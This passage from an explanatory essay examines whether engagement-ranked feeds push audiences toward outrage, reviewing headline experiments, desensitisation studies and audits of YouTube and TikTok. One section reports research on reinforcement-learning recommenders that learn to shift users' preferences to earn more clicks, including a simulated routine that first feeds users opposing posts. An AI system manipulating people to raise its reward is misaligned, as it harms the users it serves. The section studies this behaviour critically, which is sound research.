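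Rathje and colleagues explain the pattern through group identity. Because sharing is public, people can show friends which side they are on by sharing an attack on the other side. This fits Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter users minded hostility toward their own side much more than toward their opponents. It also suggests that the same post can please one side and outrage the other, and draw reactions from both.

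### What people click on

Clicking is private, and experiments have tested what prompts it. Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 and known for its clickbait, often had its editors propose 25 headlines for a story. It then showed a few of them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. Because the story stayed the same and the headlines were shown at random, a difference in clicks came from the wording. A study of other people's tweets can't establish that kind of cause.

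*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. In one test of headlines for a story about cannabis, the most successful headline contained the word "shit", and 0.94% of the people who saw it clicked. The least successful called the subject "kind of important", and 0.58% clicked.

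Most differences were far smaller than that. The average click rate was 1.39%, so a typical negative word added roughly three clicks for every 10,000 times Upworthy showed a headline. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, used the same archive to predict which of two headlines would win, based on emotional words, pronouns, length and a few other features. Their predictions were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negativity helps a headline, but other factors account for most of what makes one headline beat another.

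Matias (2024) later explained that in about 22% of the archive's tests, Upworthy's servers had probably shown everyone the same headline for a while before switching to the next, so readers were not randomly assigned to headlines. Both research teams repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests and got almost identical results. Each team had also had its plan approved by a journal before seeing the main data, which left little room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

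The emotions that drew clicks differed from those that research links to sharing. Words related to sadness raised the click rate, those related to fear lowered it, and those related to anger had no clear effect. Headlines with moral words got fewer clicks. In the tweets that Brady and colleagues studied, sadness was associated with 27% fewer retweets, and moral-emotional words with more. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click on what they want to know about and share what they want others to see them sharing. If so, ranking by clicks will favour different kinds of provocation from ranking by shares or replies.

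The reason negative words draw clicks at all is less disputed. People notice threatening things quickly, from infancy onward, and weigh bad news more heavily than good, probably because knowing about a danger helps them avoid it. Upworthy described itself as a positive news outlet, so negative words drew more clicks even from readers who had come for good news.

### Whether the reaction wears off

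The same experiments provide weak evidence that audiences adapt. Headlines that Upworthy tested later got fewer clicks, and the decline was much larger than any effect of wording. The odds of a click fell by about 27% for each standard deviation increase in the site's age, while a standard deviation increase in negative wording raised them by 1.5%.

Robertson and colleagues think that the headlines worked best while they were new to readers. That is plausible, but over the same period other publishers borrowed Upworthy's methods and Facebook changed its policies in response to them, so the site's visitors in 2015 may have differed from those in 2013. If readers did tire of the style, they responded by clicking less, and the experiments can't show whether a more shocking headline would have won them back.

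Most research on how people get used to unpleasant material concerns violent entertainment, especially video games. Psychologists call habituation to violence, or to other people's pain, desensitisation. Many studies compare habitual players of violent games with other people, so they don't show whether the games dulled the players' reactions or whether less sensitive people choose violent games. Short experiments address this by assigning some people a violent game and others a peaceful one. Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*, note that such experiments fairly consistently find weaker reactions after violent play. But nearly all of them measure reactions shortly after the game, when stress or a passing mood could explain the weaker reactions.

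Even the immediate desensitising effect of a violent game can be slight. In *Desensitized gamers?*, Miedzobrodzka, van Hooff and colleagues (2023) showed 56 boys aged 12 to 16 photographs of hands, some in painful situations, before and just after 40 minutes of a violent game. Recordings of their brain activity showed mixed and modest signs of short-term desensitisation. Boys who habitually played violent games did not respond more weakly than the others, but boys who saw more antisocial material across all media responded more weakly on one of two measures.

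Studies that follow the same people for longer are better at testing whether changes last. In-Mind's *Viral and harmful* describes one by the psychologists Krahé and Möller, in which German adolescents who regularly used violent media showed less empathy and more physical aggression over twelve months. Such a study can help establish whether the violent media use came first, but it is less able to rule out a common cause, such as having friends who play violent games and pick fights.

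Lengersdorff and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid these problems. They recruited 89 men with little or no experience of violent games and had them play *Grand Theft Auto V* repeatedly over two weeks. One group had to kill as many characters as possible, and each man killed 2,845 on average. The other group played a version without violence and photographed the characters instead. Before and after the two weeks, the men lay in a brain scanner while another person received painful electric shocks. The men rated how much the shocks hurt that person and how unpleasant they were to witness. After the two weeks, they also looked at violent pictures.

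The researchers compared two hypotheses, that violent play weakened the reactions and that it had no effect. The ratings of the other person's pain were about three times as likely if violent play had no effect, the ratings of unpleasantness nearly eight times as likely, and the results for the violent pictures between six and seven times as likely. The brain scans also favoured no effect, but less strongly, and several of those measurements were inconclusive.

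This is the best single test here of whether a couple of weeks of exposure has lasting effects, and it found none. Lengersdorff and colleagues caution that longer play, or more vulnerable people, might give a different result. Two weeks is also short compared with the years people spend on a feed. If the emotional response fell by 3% every two weeks, an experiment of this size could easily miss it, but after a year the response would be less than half as strong. There is no evidence that anything like this happens, but it is hard for a short experiment to rule it out.

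Meta-analyses have not settled the dispute. According to the review *Kill the Enemy*, a 2010 meta-analysis linked violent games to greater desensitisation and short-term decreases in empathy. Lengersdorff and colleagues describe the effects in several meta-analyses as small but consistent, and add that other researchers attribute them to selective reporting and biased analyses. For example, if twenty laboratories each run a small study of an effect that does not exist, one or two will probably appear to find it by chance. If journals publish only those studies, a meta-analysis of the published work will find a consistent effect.

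Insults and contempt are more likely to appear in feeds than simulated killings, but there is much less evidence about their effects. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* reviewed research on how encountering hate affects people and communities. The studies covered 43 outcomes, but 19 of these were each examined in only one study. Most of the averages for the other outcomes were based on two or three studies, and the reviewers could not rule out publication bias either.

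Perhaps the most relevant finding is that people condemn a piece of misinformation less after seeing it repeatedly, an earlier result that Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025) confirmed in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*. This is a shift in what people find acceptable, which is closer to what the escalation claim requires than a weaker reaction to a picture. But people who get used to one false story may not get used to false stories in general. Someone who has grown tired of a particular insult can still be shocked by a new one that is no worse. Escalation requires people to get used to a whole class of material, which is much harder to show.

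### Stronger material, or something else

If people do react less after a while, they might look for something stronger, as Tufekci's restaurant customers did. They might also keep watching the same things with less feeling, or get bored and do something else. Only the search for something stronger drives escalation, and experiments that measure ratings or brain activity do not show what people would choose next.

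Some evidence suggests that audiences want violence less than producers assume. Weaver (2006), in *Reconceptualizing Attraction to Media Violence*, separated what people choose to watch from what they enjoy. A meta-analysis of earlier studies found that violence had no effect on choice and reduced enjoyment. Weaver then edited five episodes of prime-time television into three versions each, with graphic violence, sanitised violence or none, and randomly assigned viewers to a version. With the amount of action controlled for, viewers enjoyed the non-violent versions more. This was true of both men and women, and of aggressive people and sensation-seekers, who are supposed to be the natural audience for violence.

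Allowing for action matters because a car chase and a shooting often come in the same scene, and viewers may like the excitement and put up with the blood. Readers of angry political posts may likewise want the news or the jokes. Still, Weaver's viewers each watched a single episode, so the experiment can't show what they would have wanted after a hundred. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to mild or strong material for several months and then letting them choose what to see. If those who had seen the strong material chose something stronger still, that would be direct evidence for the missing step. If Zuckerberg was right that people react most to posts they later say they dislike, enjoyment is also a poor guide to engagement.

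### How adaptation turns a bias into a drift

The earlier example, in which normal rose from 10 to 22 in a year, followed a simple rule. Let N be what the audience regards as normal, and let the content that wins the most engagement always sit a distance d above it. In each round, normal moves a fraction a of the way toward the winning content:

winning content = N + d

new N = N + a × (winning content − N) = N + (a × d)

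As a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose normal starts at 0, a = 0.2 and d = 1. Normal then rises by 0.2 every round without limit, and the winning content rises with it. If a = 0, the winning content stays at 1, which is the constant bias of the milder claim.

Now suppose that rules, advertisers or disgust prevent anything above 2 from appearing. The ceiling makes no difference for the first five rounds, but then the winning content reaches 2 and stops rising.

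| Round | Normal / winning content, no ceiling | Normal / winning content, ceiling of 2 | Normal / winning content, no adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 5 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| 10 | 2 / 3 | 1.67 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| 20 | 4 / 5 | 1.96 / 2 | 0 / 1 |

What the audience considers normal keeps rising after the content reaches its ceiling. By round 20 the audience regards 1.96 as ordinary, so even the most provocative content possible is barely provocative. If people react to how far content is from normal, engagement should then fall, much as Upworthy's clicks did, even though the feed is as extreme as it can be.

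The limit must also stay fixed to restrain escalation. If the people who write the rules get used to the content as everyone else does, and keep the limit one unit above what they now consider normal, it rises by 0.2 a round and restrains nothing. This would make Zuckerberg's remark that engagement peaks near the limit, wherever it lies, more worrying, because each relaxation of the rules would also move the peak outward.

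The distance d might also be negative. If people get tired of unpleasantness and the posts that do best are half a unit milder than normal, then at the same rate of adaptation normal falls by 0.1 each round, and the feed grows milder. Weaver's viewers would have pushed television in that direction if broadcasters had chosen programmes by how much people enjoyed them. But feeds rank posts by engagement, and Facebook's research and most of the evidence on political hostility suggest that d is positive for engagement, at least for some kinds of content.

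The value of *a* is much less certain, and it does not need to be large. At *a* = 0.01, normal takes a hundred rounds to rise by one unit. If a round lasts a week, a two-week experiment would have to detect a change of 0.02 units, but normal would rise by more than five units over ten years.

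## Whether recommenders change what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks ranking software can have an incentive to change its audience as well as follow it. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* considers an algorithm that earns a reward whenever a user clicks. Russell argues that the algorithm can earn more if it learns to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if it just shows people what they like, because it can then pick items the user is very likely to click on. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and that the consequences include a resurgence of fascism. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing ...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this passage and expresses doubt that it describes today's systems. *Algorithms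 that change us* quotes more of the passage, in which Russell allows that there may be articles that die-hard centrists reliably click on too.

The argument has three premises. The system must count rewards many steps ahead, so that it can give up a click now to gain several later. Its recommendations must change what people like. And people must click more after the change. Predictability alone isn't enough, since someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but gives the system no reward. The third premise can also apply to interests other than politics. A keen home cook may click on recipes as reliably as a partisan clicks on outrage, so the system might just as well push people toward cooking.

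### A two-step example

Suppose a user will see two posts, each either moderate or extreme. In this invented example, the user has a 50% chance of clicking on a moderate post and a 30% chance of clicking on an extreme one. But seeing one extreme post gives this user a taste for them, which raises the chance of clicking on a second extreme post to 80%.

| First post, then second post | Expected clicks |
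|---|---|
| Moderate, moderate | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Moderate, extreme | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Extreme, moderate | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Extreme, extreme | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

A system that only predicts the next click shows the moderate post both times, because 50% is higher than 30%. It is not rewarded for changing what people want. X's published formula is similarly short-sighted.

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a whole sequence, so it can find the sequence that totals 1.1. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. In the example, starting with the extreme post yields more reward if 0.3 + 0.8γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true when γ is above two thirds. Training strengthens whatever sequences brought in more clicks, so the software can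 learn to start with the extreme post without any concept of taste or any wish to alter it.

A short-sighted system can still produce the same result if it can't tell which users have already seen extreme posts and so predicts the same average click rate for everyone. If a share *s* of users have seen one, the average for extreme posts is 0.3 + 0.5*s*, which exceeds the moderate posts' 0.5 once *s* passes 40%. Links from friends or other websites could push *s* past that point. The next time engineers retrain the model, it will put extreme posts first for everybody, and the remaining users will acquire the taste too. As with habituation, no part of the system is designed to change users' tastes.

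The engineers' own tests can have a similar effect if they compare two short-sighted versions and keep the one with more clicks. A version that happens to favour extreme posts gets fewer clicks than the other on the first post (0.3 against 0.5) but more over both steps (1.1 against 1.0), so the engineers will keep it only if the test covers both steps.

### Simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) named Russell's worry "user tampering" and defined it in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first circulated in 2021. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something it would not have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences. Opening with the extreme post in the example above would qualify.

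They then trained a recommender on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each user received 30 posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The recommender used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each choice in each situation.

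With left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-stage routine. It used roughly the first quarter of the posts to identify the user's political side. Then it showed mostly right-wing posts, which got few clicks. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the user had by then come to like more. It followed the same routine for right-wing users with the sides swapped, and it showed the centrist roughly what a centrist would like.

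The routine worked because Kasirzadeh and Evans had built a backlash into the simulated users, so that posts from the other side made them more likely to click on their own side's posts. They based this on research suggesting that opposing views can sometimes polarise people. The simulation shows that Q-learning can find and use such an effect if it exists, but doesn't measure how strong the effect is in real people. Twitter's ranking in 2023 also showed people extra posts from their political opponents, but a system that optimises only for immediate engagement, and counts angry replies as engagement, would do that anyway.

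It is also unclear how much the tampering gained. A simple rule earned similar rewards by recommending the first ten posts at random and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because training kept arriving at the manipulative routine although a safer one was available. But the ten random posts would have caused some backlash too, so the comparison doesn't show how much the manipulation itself added. If the advantage is small, real data may be too noisy for a system to learn to manipulate people. The Forum post argues similarly against Russell that changing people is hard and that a recommender probably gains far more by showing them what they would already click on.

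*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way for a company to estimate, before releasing a new recommender, how it would shift users' preferences. The company would train a model on records of what users had been offered and what they had chosen, to infer their preferences at each step. The company could then simulate the same users with the new recommender and see how their preferences changed.

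Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove the users toward one spot, and a short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. These results depended on assumptions about the users. They drifted toward tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, and they chose less randomly in some parts of the circle, which made those parts more rewarding for the recommender. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning's incentive to manipulate users would lead to manipulation.

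They also tried penalising shifts outside a "safe" range. One reference point was the preferences a user started with, and the other was the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The scores below show how much users engaged with what they chose, and how much the same items would have been worth to them under each set of reference preferences:

| Recommender | Engagement | By starting preferences | By random-feed preferences |
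|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but with items that users would originally have given a slightly negative value. The penalty fixed this, but engagement fell by 30%, to below that of the short-sighted system. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight, though a company that depends on advertising probably would not.

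A random feed is also a doubtful guide to how tastes would change naturally, since a random selection from a site full of conspiracy videos would contain many of them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, raise a different objection: people sometimes want their tastes to change. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them, and a recommender that helped with this could incur a penalty. They suggest asking people about their meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, but admit that a recommender might then change those instead.

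### Live systems and real people

Companies use reinforcement learning in recommenders. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues cited work by YouTube, Meta and others that had brought significant gains in practice, and Facebook had experimented with using the method to adjust notifications. Such papers don't reveal how much of a feed the method controls, or over what period the reward is calculated. A system that plans over the next ten minutes might learn to keep someone watching without having any incentive to change that person's politics. Carroll and colleagues also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

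A direct test would randomly assign people to a long-horizon recommender or a short-sighted one for several months, then let both groups choose from the same options. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested only whether more slanted recommendations change people at all. The researchers built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each new video from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. For others, the four were split evenly between the two sides. In the fourth experiment, people watched a sequence that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

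The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. This counts against the idea that an evening on YouTube radicalises large numbers of people. It is weaker evidence against Russell's argument, which concerns what people click on rather than their views on policy. Someone could come to prefer angry videos about guns without changing their mind about gun law. The sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

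### The dispute over YouTube

Researchers have tested Tufekci's claim that YouTube leads viewers to ever more extreme videos far more than they have tested Russell's. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) analysed 72 million comments on 349 channels. Besides ordinary media channels, the study covered the "Intellectual Dark Web" of contrarian academics and podcasters, the "Alt-lite", which flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the "Alt-right", which embraced them.

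About 12% of people who had commented only on the two milder groups in 2017 went on to comment on an Alt-right video, compared with at most 5% of those who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40% of people commenting on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder groups.

Many commenters did move toward more extreme channels, but it is much less clear whether YouTube's recommendations moved them. The researchers collected recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who started at an Alt-lite channel and followed five in a row. The viewer came across an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts when following recommended channels, and about once in 2,000 when following recommended videos. These recommendations were not personalised, and commenters in earlier years may have seen very different ones. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019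 and said the changes cut watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) uses the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right videos were no more common late in a viewing session than early on, or in long sessions than in short ones. If recommendations were leading people step by step toward the far right, these videos should have been more common both late in sessions and in long ones. The page viewed immediately before a far-right video was another YouTube video in 36% of cases, an outside website in 41% and the YouTube homepage in 8%. Since the homepage also consists largely of recommendations, the recommender could have played a part in 44% of the views. The equivalent figure for mainstream left-leaning videos is 51%.

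The study also seems to contradict the migration that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found, but both findings could be right. In an average month, only about 2% of the audience for "anti-woke" channels, which overlap heavily with the Intellectual Dark Web, moved to the far-right audience, while about 6% of the far-right audience moved the other way. Because the anti-woke audience was larger, that 2% could still have supplied many of the far right's new viewers. Many far-right viewers had started with the milder channels, even though most people who watched those channels never became far-right viewers.

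One result fits the escalation claim better than the study's conclusions suggest. After 2016, the far-right audience shrank slightly but watched a good deal more, and far-right videos' share of all time spent on YouTube rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. The records can't show whether the videos had become more extreme.

### Why bots and people give different answers

Browsing records show what people watched but not what YouTube offered them, so many audits use sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate a user and record the recommendations. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* found that accounts trained on very right-wing videos received a growing number of far-right recommendations as they kept watching. The accounts always clicked on the video YouTube listed as "up next", so the audit shows what would happen to users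 who did the same.

Suppose that one in ten of YouTube's recommendations to a far-right viewer is far-right, compared with one in a hundred for a centrist. A bot that copies the far-right viewer's history and then clicks on recommendations at random will get ten times as much far-right material as a bot that does the same with the centrist's history. An auditor who compares the two bots could fairly conclude that YouTube recommends extremist videos to people who already watch them. But the real viewer picks out the far-right recommendations and also visits favourite channels directly, so half of what they watch is far-right. Someone who compares the viewer with the bot could just as fairly conclude that the recommender is a moderating influence.

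Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues made this second comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). For each of 125 real viewing histories, most of them heavy in far-right videos, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then continued with what the real person had watched next, while the other three followed recommendations by fixed rules. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average, and the gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right videos to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but persisted longer on the homepage.

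This is strong evidence that in 2023, YouTube's desktop recommender was not pushing people beyond what they would have chosen anyway, but it can't show where those choices came from. The histories date from 2021 and 2022, when some of these people may already have been following YouTube's recommendations for years. If the recommender had given somebody a taste for the far right in 2017, that taste would appear in the experiment as the person's own preference.

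For *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) asked 1,639 Americans to use their own accounts in autumn 2020, rather than relying on simulated viewers. Some participants clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most, and others followed a rule, such as always taking the second one. Republicans got more conservative recommendations than other people only in the group that chose freely. In both groups, recommendations closely resembled the video on screen, became narrower, and drifted toward moderately conservative material regardless of the person's party. On average, they did not become steadily more extreme.

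Studies also differ in what they count as a pathway. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* reports that six of seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommender in creating routes to it. In one of these studies, viewers could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks. YouTube has reason to fix that route, but few people may take it. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) recorded both the recommendations people received and the videos they watched, and found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and external links.

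### Recent audits of short videos

Short-video apps might have stronger effects, because users don't choose the next video. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 bots in September 2025 and January 2026. The bots used a language model to select which videos to watch and like. In the most informative test, 32 bots began with 25 videos on one divisive topic, then for 15 days liked any further videos that took their side or were about cooking.

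The results depended heavily on the topic. Bots interested in US politics found 5,117 political videos, and the proportion stayed high but didn't keep rising. Those interested in the flat-earth theory found 735 videos on it, those interested in vaccines found 126, and those interested in climate change found 6. For these three topics, cooking videos gradually took over the feed. The popularity of cooking doesn't fully explain this, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics were both very popular. TikTok may suppress subjects that attract misinformation, but the audit can't confirm it.

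*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) found a similar move away from politics. Recommendations that started from videos about the South China Sea or Taiwan's election turned to entertainment almost at once.

*Normalizing toxicity* reports the most alarming recent figure. Over five days, the share of misogynistic videos in the TikTok feeds of four simulated young people rose from 13% to 56%. Part of that rise reflects how TikTok responds to any interest on a new account. In another of Pecher and colleagues' tests, relevant videos, nearly all of them about cooking, quickly grew to about 70% of the feed. The change in tone is harder to explain this way. Early videos sympathised with lonely men, while later ones expressed anger and assigned blame. But for two of the four simulated users, softer material later began to replace the overtly misogynistic videos.

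Pecher and colleagues measured each video's topic and which side it took, but not how extreme it was, so political videos could have become more extreme while their share of the feed stayed the same. The bots also followed the same instructions about what to like on day 15 as on day 1. They can therefore show what a feed offers someone with fixed tastes, but not whether it changes what people want.

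## How creators, politicians and newsrooms respond to the reward

A ranking rule affects what people post as well as what they see. People who want an audience notice which posts do well and make more like them, which soon changes the posts the software has to choose from. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes an email in which he said that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals were struggling.

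### Quality and tricks

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this kind of pressure mathematically. Each creator makes one post and chooses its quality and how many "gaming tricks" to use, such as sensational wording or a misleading headline. Both quality and tricks raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. Users like quality and dislike tricks. The platform shows each user the most engaging post they would still be willing to read, and users leave if they find nothing worth reading.

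The simplest version of the model can be written like this, with invented numbers:

engagement = quality + tricks

value to the user = 5 + quality − tricks

cost to the creator = quality + (0.25 × tricks)

A user gets a value of 5 from a post that took no effort to make, such as a friend's holiday photo. A place in the feed is worth 10 to a creator, so no creator will put more than 10 into getting one.

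Suppose Ana writes a post with a quality of 3 and no tricks. Its engagement is 3, and it is worth 8 to the user. Ben writes an equally good post but adds 8 points of tricks, which raises its engagement to 11 and lowers its value to the user to 0. That is just enough to stop the user leaving, so Ben wins the place. Ana can't win it back by adding 9 points of tricks to the same post, because its value would fall to −1 and the user would leave. She has to improve the post too. With a quality of 4 and 9 points of tricks, her post has an engagement of 13 and is still worth 0 to the user. Ben can answer with a quality of 5 and 10 points of tricks. They reach the limit at a quality of 7 and 12 points of tricks, where a post costs 10 to make.

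In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, tricks and quality rise together because a better post can carry more tricks before the reader gives up. The researchers looked for the same pattern on Twitter, using tweets that Milli and colleagues collected. They treated an author's anger as a trick and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This only weakly supports the model. Likes are a form of engagement, so the correlation may just mean that angry tweets get more likes.

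### What users get out of it

In the model, creators choose at the same time rather than taking turns. Neither can settle on one predictable post, because the other could narrowly beat it, so they vary their choices at random. Immorlica and colleagues worked out how often each choice would come up once neither creator could gain by changing strategy. For the numbers above, their formulas give these averages for the post that a user sees:

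| Platform ranks by | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 4.34 | 9.31 | 13.65 | 0.03 |
| Quality | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 | 11.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Users are worse off under engagement ranking than if the platform picked posts at random. Random choice gives creators no reason to make an effort or use tricks, so users keep the 5 points they get from an effortless post. This result depends on effortless posts having some value and on users being alike. When users differ in how well they tolerate tricks, either method can leave them better off.

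Quality also falls when tricks take more effort, because creators have less effort left for quality. If tricks took no effort in this example, average quality would rise from 4.34 to 6.67. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that publishing ranking formulas, as X has done, could improve quality by making the formulas easier to game. But users in the example would gain nothing, because creators would also raise tricks to an average of 11.67, and the value to the user would be zero.

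In the table, ranking by engagement produces about twice as much engagement as ranking by quality. Immorlica and colleagues proved that the order can reverse when users' tolerance for tricks varies widely. Suppose there are 100 equal groups of users, each with a different tolerance. Under engagement ranking, a creator who tailors a post to one group may win only a hundredth of the audience, worth 0.1 points, and has little reason to invest more than that in quality. Under quality ranking, one good post without tricks can win everybody, so creators keep investing in quality. Total engagement is then higher under quality ranking, as long as most users' tolerance is low enough that tricks alone don't attract much engagement. The proof uses a constructed case with two creators and tricks that take no effort, so it shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. A platform also can't observe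 quality directly, though it could ask users about it.

### How firm the limit is

The risk that users will leave limits the use of tricks. In the example, tricks never go above 12, however long Ana and Ben compete. The model therefore predicts a constant bias toward tricks, with no escalation.

However, the limit rises if users become more tolerant. If each point of tricks bothered them half as much, the most extreme post worth making would have 20 points of tricks instead of 12, and its quality would drop from 7 to 5. If exposure made users a little more tolerant every year, the limit would rise every year too. Immorlica and colleagues hold tolerance fixed, so their model can't show whether that happens.

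The brake also relies on people leaving when a post isn't worth their time. Facebook found that people engage more with borderline posts, even ones they say they dislike, which suggests that many stay.

### Learning from likes

People who post online can see how many likes they get, even though most aren't working out an optimal strategy. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of them had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from an overbooked plane. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish.

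When the likes and shares for a person's outraged tweets doubled, they posted 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. The estimate adjusts for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much outrage they had posted in the past week. For someone who normally posts ten outraged tweets a day, that is about one extra outraged tweet every four days.

Small daily increases in outrage may or may not add up. People posted more outrage after getting more feedback than their average for the previous week, so a higher level of feedback should stop having this effect once they come to expect it. People who had been tweeting for longer also responded less to recent feedback. But disappointing feedback was followed by less outrage in only one of the two groups. If people learn more from their successes than from their failures, outrage could keep rising.

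Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants increasingly chose them even if the network had looked calm at first. In the second, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those instead. Because the researchers gave participants an incentive to maximise likes, the experiments show that people can learn what an audience rewards, but are weaker evidence of how much people care about likes in everyday use.

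The study measured what people wrote rather than what they felt. A person who is tired of being angry may keep writing angry tweets because those tweets get engagement. If so, fatigue would restrain creators less than it restrains their audiences.

### Parties after Facebook's 2018 change

Political parties employ people to watch these numbers. After Facebook gave comments and shares more weight in 2018, its researchers heard complaints from parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". According to documents Hagey and Horwitz saw, some European parties had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

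These are the parties' own accounts, and it is easier to blame an algorithm than to take responsibility for an ugly campaign. A Washington Post article, reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021), compared the complaints with an analysis of Polish parties' public posts by Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to get many shares, as the parties had said. But the opposition party Civic Platform had become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, well before Facebook's change. The main page of the governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018.

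Batorski looked only at official pages, and many of the political attacks took place elsewhere. For example, Law and Justice's campaign rhetoric against LGBT "ideology" did not appear on its main account. The reward for negative posts probably increased in Poland, but the evidence that parties changed their behaviour because of it is much weaker, and the most striking figure is one unnamed team's estimate of its own behaviour.

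The effect of Facebook's ranking change is also hard to isolate in Spain. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. Facebook changed its ranking during that period, but the separatism dispute could have caused the rise on its own.

Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages in the United States. By autumn 2018, engagement with Republican pages had risen significantly on Facebook but not on Twitter. Comparing the platforms can remove some of the influence of national politics, so the difference suggests that something about Facebook had changed. It doesn't show whether local Republicans changed what they posted.

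Facebook replied to the leaks that the ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true, but the parties had made the narrower complaint that the change rewarded attacks.

### Publishers and headline tests

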